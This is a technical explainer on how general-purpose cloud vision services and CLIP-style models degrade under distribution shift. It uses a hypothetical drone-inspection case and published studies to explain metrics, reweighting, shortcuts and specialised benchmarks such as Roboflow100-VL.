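# General-purpose vision services under distribution shift, and how to validate them for specialised domains

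## What a vision service is and what distribution shift means

A vision service is a pretrained image-recognition model that customers use over the internet. The customer's software sends a photograph and receives labels or text. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the images used to train it. Developers use these services to make photo libraries searchable, filter indecent uploads and check that workers on a site wear protective equipment. Some also send X-rays, photographs of factory parts or drone pictures, which may look little like the images the provider used to train and test the model. This mismatch is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the mix of images and correct labels in training or testing and the mix in actual use. A service that does well on the provider's images can therefore do badly on the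 customer's.

### One photograph through a service

A hypothetical power company flies drones along its lines and collects 10,000 photographs a month of insulators, the porcelain or glass bodies that hold a live wire away from the tower. The company wants to find the two per cent of photographs that show a cracked insulator.

Its software might send a photograph to Rekognition, the vision service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, the request contains a JPEG or PNG image, or a pointer to one in AWS storage, and may include a maximum number of labels and a minimum confidence score. A confidence score indicates how certain a label is; Rekognition's scores run from 0 to 100. The service returns only labels that score at least the minimum, which is 55 by default. In AWS's example, a picture of a lighthouse on a coast is labelled "lighthouse" with a score of 98.5,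 "rock" with 79.2 and "sea" with 75.1. Each label comes with its parents in a hierarchy ("vehicle" is a parent of "car") and, for common objects, a bounding box, the rectangle that marks where the object is in the picture.

The customer decides how to act on the scores. The power company's software compares each score with a threshold that the company chooses. If the threshold is 80, for example, a label that scores 80 or more puts the photograph in a queue for an inspector, who may send a crew. The company can change the threshold, but lowering it below the minimum score set in the request has no further effect, because the service has already discarded the labels below that minimum.

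### Fixed labels, custom labels and free text

Rekognition's label detection is a fixed-label service, meaning Amazon decides which labels exist and the customer can filter the list but not extend it. Google's Cloud Vision works in much the same way, though in Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* the scores run from 0 to 1, and boxes come from a separate object-localisation function rather than with plain labels. However accurate the service is, a fixed list may lack the labels the power company needs. If the list has "insulator" but no label for a crack, the service may label every cracked insulator correctly without reporting the crack.

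Other services train a model on labelled images that the customer uploads, typically by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on images from the new domain. Google Cloud's *Prepare image training data for classification* recommends about 1,000 images per label, with a minimum of ten, and advises that the most common label should have at most 100 times as many images as the rarest. At 200 cracked insulators a month, the power company would need five months of flights to reach 1,000. Google also cautions that these models are "optimized for photographs of objects in the real world", a category that excludes X-rays, and that if a person could not learn to assign a label after looking for a second or two, the model probably could not either. A hairline crack a few pixels wide might well be too hard for a person to recognise that quickly.

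Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, need no training examples. The company sends a photograph with an instruction such as "draw a box around every cracked insulator", which practitioners call zero-shot use. OpenAI's *Images and vision* describes such requests, with the image supplied as a web address, encoded data or a stored file. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, can also return boxes, and Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* gives their coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Its sample output contains a box and a label but no confidence score, so the company has no score to compare with its threshold. The company can ask the model to write a score, but that score may not be well calibrated, meaning that it may not match the share of labels that are correct.

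Customers can buy all three kinds in October 2026, though Microsoft is withdrawing two products. It will retire Image Analysis, the fixed-label service in its Azure cloud, on 25 September 2028. Calls will fail after that date, so a power company that validated the service this month would get less than two years of use out of the work. For most uses, Microsoft points customers to GPT models or to Content Understanding, a managed service built on generative models. Support for Custom Vision, which customers train themselves, ends on the same day, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Custom Vision*. Its suggested replacements include a conventional service, Azure Machine Learning AutoML, as well as generative ones. The other two providers have withdrawn less. Google Cloud lists only celebrity recognition and an on-premises text reader as withdrawn from Cloud Vision. Its *Train and use your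 own models* still lists image classification and object detection, although Google Cloud shut the related products for text and video in 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, streaming video and bulk image analysis have been closed to new customers since 30 April 2026, and the rest of Rekognition is unaffected.

### What the customer cannot see

Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points*, studied the questions programmers asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, about the vision services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. They noted that providers hid the training data, the training algorithm and the evaluation procedure, and often offered no properly versioned address for programs to call. The questions were basic. One programmer could not work out what "score" meant, and another asked whether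 Google had published its full list of labels.

AWS now publishes a list of Rekognition's labels and returns the model's version number with each answer. But customers cannot request a particular version, so they can record that the model has changed but cannot decline the change. Google's customers have a little more control. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* describe periods, usually of 90 days, in which customers can still request the older model or try the newer one. Customers have the most control over models they train themselves. With AWS's *DetectCustomLabels*, they specify the model version in the request. AWS advertises in *What is Amazon Rekognition?* that the general service "routinely learns from new data", which is good for most buyers but also means that the answers for the same photograph can change (API shift).

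The definitions of a service's labels are harder to find than their names. A list may contain "crack" without the rule annotators followed in applying it, so the customer does not know whether a chipped rim counts. The scores are no clearer. Google Cloud defines its score as the "overall score of the result", which explains little.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. A source of images, such as the provider's training collection or the power company's drones, has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of drawing image x together with label y. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution in training differs from the one in deployment:

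P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, and the main kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, while the correct label for any given image, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the power company might buy drones with a different camera, or fly in January when there is snow on the crossarms. An engineer would still label cracks by the same rule as before. Customers can also cause covariate shift by the way they handle files. Google Cloud accepts training images of up to 30 MB but limits images sent for prediction to 1.5 MB, so a company that trains on full-size photographs may have to compress the images it sends afterwards. Rekognition uses the camera's orientation data to turn JPEG files upright but doesn't do this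 for PNG files, so if the company's software switched from JPEG to PNG, some photographs of insulators could be analysed sideways.

Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, if crews replace the oldest insulators on the network, the next month's 10,000 photographs might contain 50 cracked insulators instead of 200, but cracked insulators would look the same as before.

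In concept shift, the meaning of the label changes. After a line failure, the company's engineers decide to label fine cracks in the glaze as "cracked" instead of "sound". The same photograph now has a different correct label, and no provider could know about the new rule unless the customer told it.

Finally, deployment may contain classes that were absent from training, meaning values of y with zero probability under the training distribution. The company installs polymer insulators, whose housings erode and burn where porcelain would crack. A classifier that chooses between "cracked" and "intact" has no correct label for a burnt insulator. Google advises customers who train their own models to consider adding a "None_of_the_above" label with suitable example images, which helps with the kinds of unlisted objects those images cover.

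These kinds of shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, prevalence shift also changes P(y | x). If a blurred photograph could show either a crack or a shadow, it is less likely to show a crack when cracks become rarer. It is therefore clearer to reserve "concept shift" for a change in the labelling rule than to use it for every change in P(y | x). Different kinds of shift can also occur together. For example, a hard winter changes the background of the photographs and may crack more insulators.

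The customer of a vision service has no access to the service's training distribution. The power company can sample its own deployment distribution as often as it likes, but it cannot calculate how far apart the two are. It can, however, measure how well the service does on photographs that its own engineers have labelled.

### Measuring the result

Three ratios cover most of what the company needs to know. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of cracked insulators that the system flags. Specificity is the share of intact insulators that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that show a crack. The lower the precision, the more of their time inspectors waste on false alarms.

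All three depend on the threshold. If the company lowers it, the system catches more cracks and raises more false alarms. Providers' defaults are only starting points because they can't account for the consequences of a missed crack for this company. Rekognition's default minimum is 55, and Microsoft set a default of 50% in the Custom Vision portal in 2018. For customer-trained models, AWS applies an assumed threshold to each label unless the customer specifies one.

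Services that draw boxes need a measure that also accounts for position, and researchers mostly use mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the same label as a true box and overlaps it enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common requirement is at least 0.5. For each class, the evaluator ranks all predictions by confidence, computes precision and recall at each point down the list, and takes the area under the resulting curve as the average precision. The mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because every class has equal weight, a respectable mean can hide a failure in the one class that matters. If nine types of tower hardware score 80 and cracked insulators score 10, the mAP is 73.

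### Why precision falls when cracks become rare

Suppose that the service, at the company's chosen threshold, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In an ordinary month it flags 180 of the 200 cracked insulators. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 intact ones, which makes 490 false alarms. Of 670 flagged photographs, 180 show a crack, so precision is 27%. In the month after the replacement programme the same model, at the same threshold, does much worse by this measure:

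| | 200 cracked in 10,000 | 50 cracked in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Cracks missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 490 | about 498 |
| Precision | 27% | about 8% |
| Share of all photographs classified correctly | 94.9% | 95.0% |

With prevalence π, the share of photographs that show a crack, the general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

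When π is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator. To raise precision to 50% at the same sensitivity, the company would need a specificity of about 98.2% in the ordinary month and about 99.5% in the month with 50 cracks. Plain accuracy, in the last row of the table, barely changes between the two months. It is also a poor guide, because a system that never flagged anything would be correct on about 98% of the photographs in the first month and 99.5% in the second.

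The same arithmetic can make precision much higher in a trial than in use. Suppose the company tests the service on 100 cracked and 100 intact insulators, as it might when cracks are scarce. The service flags 90 of the cracked ones and 5 of the intact ones, for a precision of 95%. On the live photographs precision falls to 27%, solely because a smaller share of the insulators are cracked. The company can correct for this with the formula if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. If the crews replaced the worst insulators first, the remaining cracks will be small, and the service will probably miss more than one in ten of them.

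## Why accuracy falls on images unlike the training data

A model is usually more accurate on some kinds of photograph than others, so its overall accuracy depends on the mix it receives. Suppose a service classifies 95% of daytime photographs correctly but only 60% of night photographs. If night photographs make up a fifth of the total, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If the power company moves most of its flights to the night and the share rises to four fifths, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, even though the model still gives the same answer to any particular photograph.

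### Reweighting a test result

With more than two types of image, the sum simply has more terms:

accuracy in deployment = Σ_k p_deploy(k) × accuracy(k)

Here k runs over the types and p_deploy(k) is the share of type k in deployment. Importance weighting extends the idea to images that nobody has sorted into types. Let correct(x) equal 1 if the model labels image x correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

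accuracy in deployment = E_train[w(x) × correct(x)], where w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

E_train is the average over labelled test images from the same source as the training images. Images that are common in deployment but rare in training count for more in this average. For example, a model might get 76 of 80 daytime test photographs right and 12 of 20 night ones. If four fifths of the deployment photographs are taken at night, each daytime test photograph has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each night one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted total is 76 × 0.25 + 12 × 4 = 67 out of 100, as before. The method assumes covariate shift. If the engineers have changed their definition of a crack, the old labels are wrong and weighting cannot correct them.

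A classifier trained to tell images from two sources apart can estimate the ratio of an image's probabilities under those sources, even though nobody can write down either probability. If the classifier saw equal numbers of images from each source and gives a probability g that an image comes from deployment, the image's weight is g/(1 − g). *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used a density ratio of this kind to pick out drawings and paintings from a web collection. The power company could compare this January's photographs with its own labelled ones from last summer, but not with the provider's hidden training images.

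The estimate becomes unreliable as p_train approaches zero. If 2 of 1,000 labelled photographs show snow and 30% of the January photographs do, each labelled snowy photograph has a weight of 150, and one wrong answer on a snowy photograph moves the estimate by 15 percentage points. When p_train is zero, the weight is undefined and the method fails. Suppose the company fits thermal cameras to some drones, so that 30% of its images are thermal, but the labelled set contains none. Even if the service is right on 95% of the ordinary photographs, overall accuracy could be anything from 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on how it handles thermal images. The company has to label some thermal images to narrow that range.

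### Rare and absent concepts

Some subjects are common on the web and others hardly appear there. Much of the research on how this affects accuracy uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on web images with their captions. CLIP converts an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. It can classify a photograph zero-shot by choosing the label that matches it best.

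Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how far such results depend on having seen the concept in training. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets and counted how often each appeared in five public training collections. An image counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

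accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images of the concept)

Each tenfold increase in images adds about the same number of percentage points of accuracy. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 images of an insulator adds five points, the next five require another 90,000 images.

Models might recognise frequent concepts better merely because the training collection contains more near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and repeated the analysis on a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more frequent concepts. The same pattern held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images. Neither check rules out that common things are easier to recognise for other reasons. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware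 Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to ruling this out because it changes how often the same concepts appear in training. It compares two models that each saw 1.28 billion samples. The model shown rare concepts more often beat the one trained with random sampling at every level of concept frequency. On rare concepts, it also beat a model that had seen twice as many samples.

Udandarao and colleagues found that over two thirds of the concepts they counted had almost negligible frequencies in the web collections they studied. The rare concepts were largely the same in each collection, even though the collections had been gathered and filtered differently, so a customer may gain little by switching to a provider that uses a different one. When the researchers tested 40 CLIP models on photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, accuracy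 was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes. The gap was narrower for larger models.

Neither insulators nor cracked objects are especially rare, but the company needs a model to recognise cracked insulators. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on images that combined objects it had seen only separately in training, and found that the frequencies of the individual objects predicted its performance. This is mildly encouraging because it means a model does not need to have seen every pairing. But the study covers pairs of tangible objects, whereas a crack is a condition of an object and is often barely visible.

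Providers of commercial models do not publish such counts, so outsiders need a substitute. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used word frequency in Google's collection of scanned books. In both English and Chinese, the frequency of an emotion's name correlated with how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised that emotion. This supports the same conclusion as the counts for CLIP, but the evidence is weaker because word frequency in books is only a rough proxy for the content of training images, and the correlation is based on few emotion labels.

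### Sensors, viewpoint and processing

A familiar object can also be hard to recognise because of how the camera and software recorded it. A model learns which patterns of pixels go with each label, and a different lens, altitude or compression setting changes those patterns.

The cleanest way to isolate this effect is to alter photographs and keep their labels, as the benchmark ImageNet-C does with ImageNet's test photographs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet-C at its strongest setting in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They tested ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and BiT, a larger network first trained on another collection, JFT-300M. They also used ObjectNet, for which crowd workers photographed objects in varied settings and positions. They trained each network many times, and the figures in brackets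 are the standard deviations between the resulting copies, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

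The larger network is far more resistant, but still loses over 30 points to motion blur, which a drone in a crosswind can easily produce. These results show that image quality alone can reduce accuracy, but they are a poor guide to the size of the loss in a current service, because the networks are old and the corruptions severe. The ObjectNet row is a less controlled comparison, because its photographs are new and cover only 113 of the ImageNet classes.

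The effect of viewpoint is harder to isolate. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (Budimir, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, with the same architecture. One was trained on 1.7 billion ordinary images and the other on 493 million satellite images. The researchers kept both versions fixed, trained a small output layer on top of each and had them outline structures in scans of the retina. They scored the overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 100 (the Dice score). On haemorrhages in wide-angle scans, the satellite version scored 42.5 and the ordinary one 37.3, although the satellite version was trained on less than a third as many images. On vessels in a set of conventional retinal photographs, the two were level at 60.5 and 60.6, even though rivers and roads seen from above look a little like blood vessels. Satellite images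 differ from ordinary ones in more than viewpoint, so the experiment doesn't show which difference helped, but it does show that a larger training collection can be less useful than a more suitable one.

### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by using a cue that happens to accompany the label. Suppose engineers photograph suspected cracks from close up, so that 90% of the cracked insulators in the company's archive appear in close-ups, compared with 10% of the intact ones. A model that flagged every close-up and ignored the porcelain would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% on test photographs from that archive. On routine flights, the drone's distance doesn't depend on the insulator's condition. If half of those photographs are close-ups, sensitivity and specificity both drop to 50%, which is no better than chance.

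D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information not in the picture, so a model that ignored them would have done worse on the test set. More test images of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, and selecting the model with the best test score would have favoured models that relied on the marks.

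In radiology, researchers worry that a model may recognise the hospital an X-ray came from and use that hospital's disease rate as a clue to the diagnosis. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tested whether networks trained on medical images keep the information such a shortcut would need. They froze the networks and trained a linear classifier to use the numbers each network produced for a chest X-ray to predict which part of the dataset the X-ray belonged to. The classifier succeeded, so the networks had kept information about the source.

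This is far from proof that a model uses the source hospital to make its diagnosis. The dataset, OpenI, has no verified hospital labels, so Bouaziz and colleagues had to use its folder names instead. A model also doesn't necessarily use all the information it retains. To demonstrate a shortcut, someone would have to change the hospital cue without altering the lungs and see whether the diagnosis changed. When Bouaziz and colleagues tried to remove the source information, the technique that removed the most also reduced performance on the medical task the most. The networks may have been relying on the source, but it is equally possible that the technique also destroyed medically useful detail.

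The power company can test this more directly on its own photographs by cropping a wide shot of an intact insulator to resemble a close-up and checking whether the service now reports a crack.

### Underspecification

With a shortcut like the ink marks, every well-trained model would be expected to have the same fault, because the cue really does help on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to a different problem, in which models trained in the same way have different faults. A model's risk is its average error on a distribution P:

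R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where f(x) is the model's answer and ℓ measures how wrong it is. Training looks for an f with low risk on the training distribution. If many different models have nearly the same low risk, training is underspecified, and accidents such as the random numbers it starts from determine which model comes out.

The paper illustrates the idea with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days, so early case counts fit both equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 15% at the peak of the second.

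D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy across the fifty models was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. The models that did slightly better on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do better on the altered ones. Copies of BiT, which was trained on a much larger collection of images, also varied, and they differed most on images with altered contrast.

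The researchers found something similar in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these photographs than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but visibly different calibration on the new one. The experiment was small and included only one unfamiliar camera, but a power company with a new drone is in much the same situation.

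A provider can therefore retrain a model, get the same score on its own tests, and unknowingly release a version that finds fewer cracked insulators.

### Accuracy on the line

Given all these ways to fail, one might expect accuracy on new images to bear little relation to accuracy on familiar ones. Quite often the relation is very close. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They measured each model on test images from its training distribution and on images from a shifted one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. On suitably stretched axes, the points fell close to a straight line:

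Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ m × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift) + c

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. It stretches differences near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996) for 219 ImageNet models tested on a second, independently collected version of ImageNet, and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years. The fit was looser for wildlife cameras in new places, with an R² of 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models that were not.

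Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simplified setting. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the images of each class form a round cloud of points with spread σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ and push the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

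Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to θ, so the last term is almost zero, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a model that is 95% accurate before the shift is about 87.5% accurate after it, and a model that is 99% accurate before the shift falls to about 94.8%.

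This is compatible with the scatter that D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compare models that range from poor to excellent, whereas the fifty copies of ResNet-50 all have the same accuracy before the shift. The line therefore predicts that they will also have the same accuracy after it, and does not explain the differences between them.

#### Effective robustness

The line also provides a baseline. A model that does better on shifted images may simply be a better model all round. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, the amount by which a model exceeds the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

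effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − predicted accuracy after the shift

If the line predicts 87.5% and the model achieves 90%, its effective robustness is 2.5 points. A model with high effective robustness can still be a worse purchase than an ordinary one. On the same line, a model with 80% accuracy before the shift should have about 72% after it. If it has 75%, its effective robustness is nearly 3 points, but a customer would still be better off with an ordinary model that falls from 95% to 87.5%. The study therefore also measures relative robustness, the change a technique makes to accuracy on the shifted images. Few of its 204 models gained on both measures, and none gained much on both.

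#### Where the relation breaks down

Miller and colleagues tested models on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the model must spot tumours. They found no usable linear relationship between accuracy at the hospitals used for training and accuracy at a new one, which differed mainly in how it stained and scanned its slides. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

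Random pixel noise also spoiled the relation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The simplified theory suggests a reason, since it produces a line only if the shift keeps the shape of the clouds and changes at most their size. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the slope can even reverse when the training data are noisy and contain enough irrelevant features, so that models that do better on familiar images do worse on unfamiliar ones.

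For someone choosing a service, the line is a reason to start with the models that do best on general tests. Using it to estimate accuracy on insulators from a provider's published accuracy would require measuring many models on both kinds of image. The Camelyon17 result also suggests that there may be no such line when images come from a new site with different equipment.

### Whether web-scale training removes the problem

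*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy fell much less than that of earlier models on several shifted versions of ImageNet, which put it well above the line. The study traced this advantage to the mix of images in CLIP's training data. Changing the number of images while keeping the mix constant altered accuracy but not effective robustness. The advantage was smaller on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, where Miller and colleagues found CLIP only slightly above the line.

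That did not explain what was special about the mix. Diverse images may have taught CLIP to recognise objects in any style. Alternatively, CLIP may have already seen images like the test images during training. Sketches, for example, are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first reported evidence for the second explanation. About 3% of the images in a standard test set of sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public web dataset that anyone can use to train a version of CLIP. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, and 35% of those with no similar counterpart. The researchers then removed every training image that resembled a test image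 more closely than anything in ImageNet did, and trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell only marginally, far less than they would expect if near-copies explained CLIP's success, so they concluded that something else in the data must matter.

The following year, Mayilvahanan and an overlapping team argued in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that this pruning had missed most of the relevant images. The pruning removed only sketches that looked like particular test sketches. They estimated that sketches, paintings and similar renditions made up about 14% of the collection before pruning and about 12% afterwards. They therefore labelled 19,000 images by hand, trained a classifier to recognise renditions and assembled a collection of 57 million images that were almost all natural photographs. CLIP trained on these did markedly worse on renditions. The new collection was also much smaller,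 but this is unlikely to explain why CLIP lost its advantage, because size alone does not change effective robustness.

The two experiments are consistent with each other. CLIP does not need a near-copy of a test image in its training data, but it does seem to need many images in the same style. If so, web-scale training helps by adding more kinds of image to the training distribution, and helps much less with kinds that are still missing. Sketches, for example, are abundant on the web, whereas close-ups of cracked porcelain taken by a company's own drones are mostly kept on the company's servers.

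Newer models might still have closed the gap. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 models on images of 560 unusual concepts, including fictional objects, odd viewpoints and things that have changed over time. A model recognised a concept if the match between image and name exceeded a threshold, which they set for each model so that only about 5% of ordinary images would pass it for any of the names. No model reached 80% on the full set of 30,752 images or 60% on a harder subset. The averages by year of release were:

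| Year of release | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

The accuracy levels call for some caution. The harder subset consists of images that an early CLIP model matched poorly with their assigned names. Some of those images came from web searches, and a few may have had the wrong name. Missing the threshold is also different from choosing the wrong label from a list. The comparison between years is sounder because every model was tested on the same images, although the groups differ in model family and size. Performance on the harder subset improved greatly after 2021 but has improved very little since 2022. All 37 models match images with text as CLIP does, so the results do not extend to multimodal models that answer in sentences. Those models need separate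 tests, preferably on real specialised images such as those in the Roboflow100-VL benchmark.

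## How well general models do on specialised images

An ordinary object can be hard for a vision service to recognise if the service's training images rarely show how it looks in a particular part of the world. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested the commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, as sold in February 2019, and a network trained only on public images. They used photographs from Dollar Street, which shows household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries and records each household's monthly income. The researchers dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", leaving 117 kinds of object. They counted an answer as correct if human annotators judged that any of the system's top five labels matched the object.

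On average, the six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on objects from households with incomes under $50 a month than on objects from households with incomes over $3,500. They were about 15 points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six labelled a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal as food, and Microsoft's service also labelled it as cheese and bread.

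DeVries and colleagues blamed the training images. Three public collections they examined contained few photographs from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia, and the people who build such collections usually start from a list of English words. The labels in Dollar Street probably explain some of the gap too. They sometimes name an object by its use. In a poor household, "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool, and a service that answered "pot" would be marked wrong.

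These figures are out of date because the providers have changed their models many times since, but the problem has persisted. CLIP, which was trained on a far larger web collection, also does worse on Dollar Street photographs from poorer homes, where its errors tend to occur with dark lighting, unusual textures and partly hidden objects.

### A benchmark of 100 specialised datasets

Images of soap are common on the web. The broadest test on images that are rare there is *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025). Four of its seven authors, including the first two, work for Roboflow, which sells tools for labelling images and training models on them. Roboflow also runs a website with more than 500,000 labelled image collections, where anyone can publish their own.

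Robicheaux and colleagues ranked the site's object-detection datasets by the number of stars users had given them. They then removed by hand those with common classes, with watermarks or with only one main object per image. They favoured ambiguous class names, such as "button", which could refer to part of a shirt or a circuit board. They checked the labels of the datasets they kept and redrew boxes where some were missing, which took 1,693 hours in all. The finished benchmark has 100 datasets with 564 classes, 164,149 images and about 1.36 million labelled objects. Some classes have scientific names, such as "steatosis" (fat in the liver), others are acronyms for finger joints, and one volleyball dataset requires the model to tell a block from a set.

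The model receives an image and the names of all the classes in that dataset, and has to draw a box around every instance. Robicheaux and colleagues score the results by mAP, averaged over ten overlap (intersection over union) thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which is stricter than using 0.50 alone. A low score can understate how useful a model is. For example, a detector might find every cracked insulator and nothing else, but draw each box a fifth of its width too far to the right. Each box would overlap the true one by 0.67, which meets only the four lowest thresholds, so the detector would score 40 instead of 100. The error would matter little to the power company, which only needs to know which photographs to inspect.

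The score also depends on the evaluation software. One medium-sized detector scored 56.4 with the standard evaluation program and 59.8 with the program its developers supply, because the two measure the area under the precision–recall curve differently. Robicheaux and colleagues used the standard program for every model.

### Results without training examples

GroundingDINO is a detector with downloadable weights that draws boxes around the objects named in a text prompt. The table compares its zero-shot scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading multimodal model in 2025. It also includes scores for GroundingDINO after fine-tuning on ten labelled objects per class, and for the smallest version of YOLOv8, a family of fast detectors, after training on each dataset's full training set.

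| Domain | GroundingDINO, zero-shot | Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | GroundingDINO, ten examples per class | YOLOv8 (smallest), full training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 21.8 | 8.4 | 31.8 | 49.5 |
| Documents | 7.9 | 13.3 | 29.6 | 56.4 |
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 22.4 | 40.8 | 53.3 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 9.7 | 37.5 | 64.0 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 3.5 | 17.9 | 49.2 |
| Sports | 13.0 | 11.2 | 33.1 | 48.8 |
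| Other | 18.1 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 54.3 |
| All 100 datasets | 15.7 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 54.9 |

Both zero-shot models did best on plants and animals, which are plentiful on the web, and almost completely failed on medical images. The industrial and aerial rows are closest to the power company's photographs, and neither is encouraging. Gemini's scores probably understate its performance, though. mAP ranks boxes by confidence score, which Gemini did not reliably provide, so Robicheaux and colleagues gave every box the same score.

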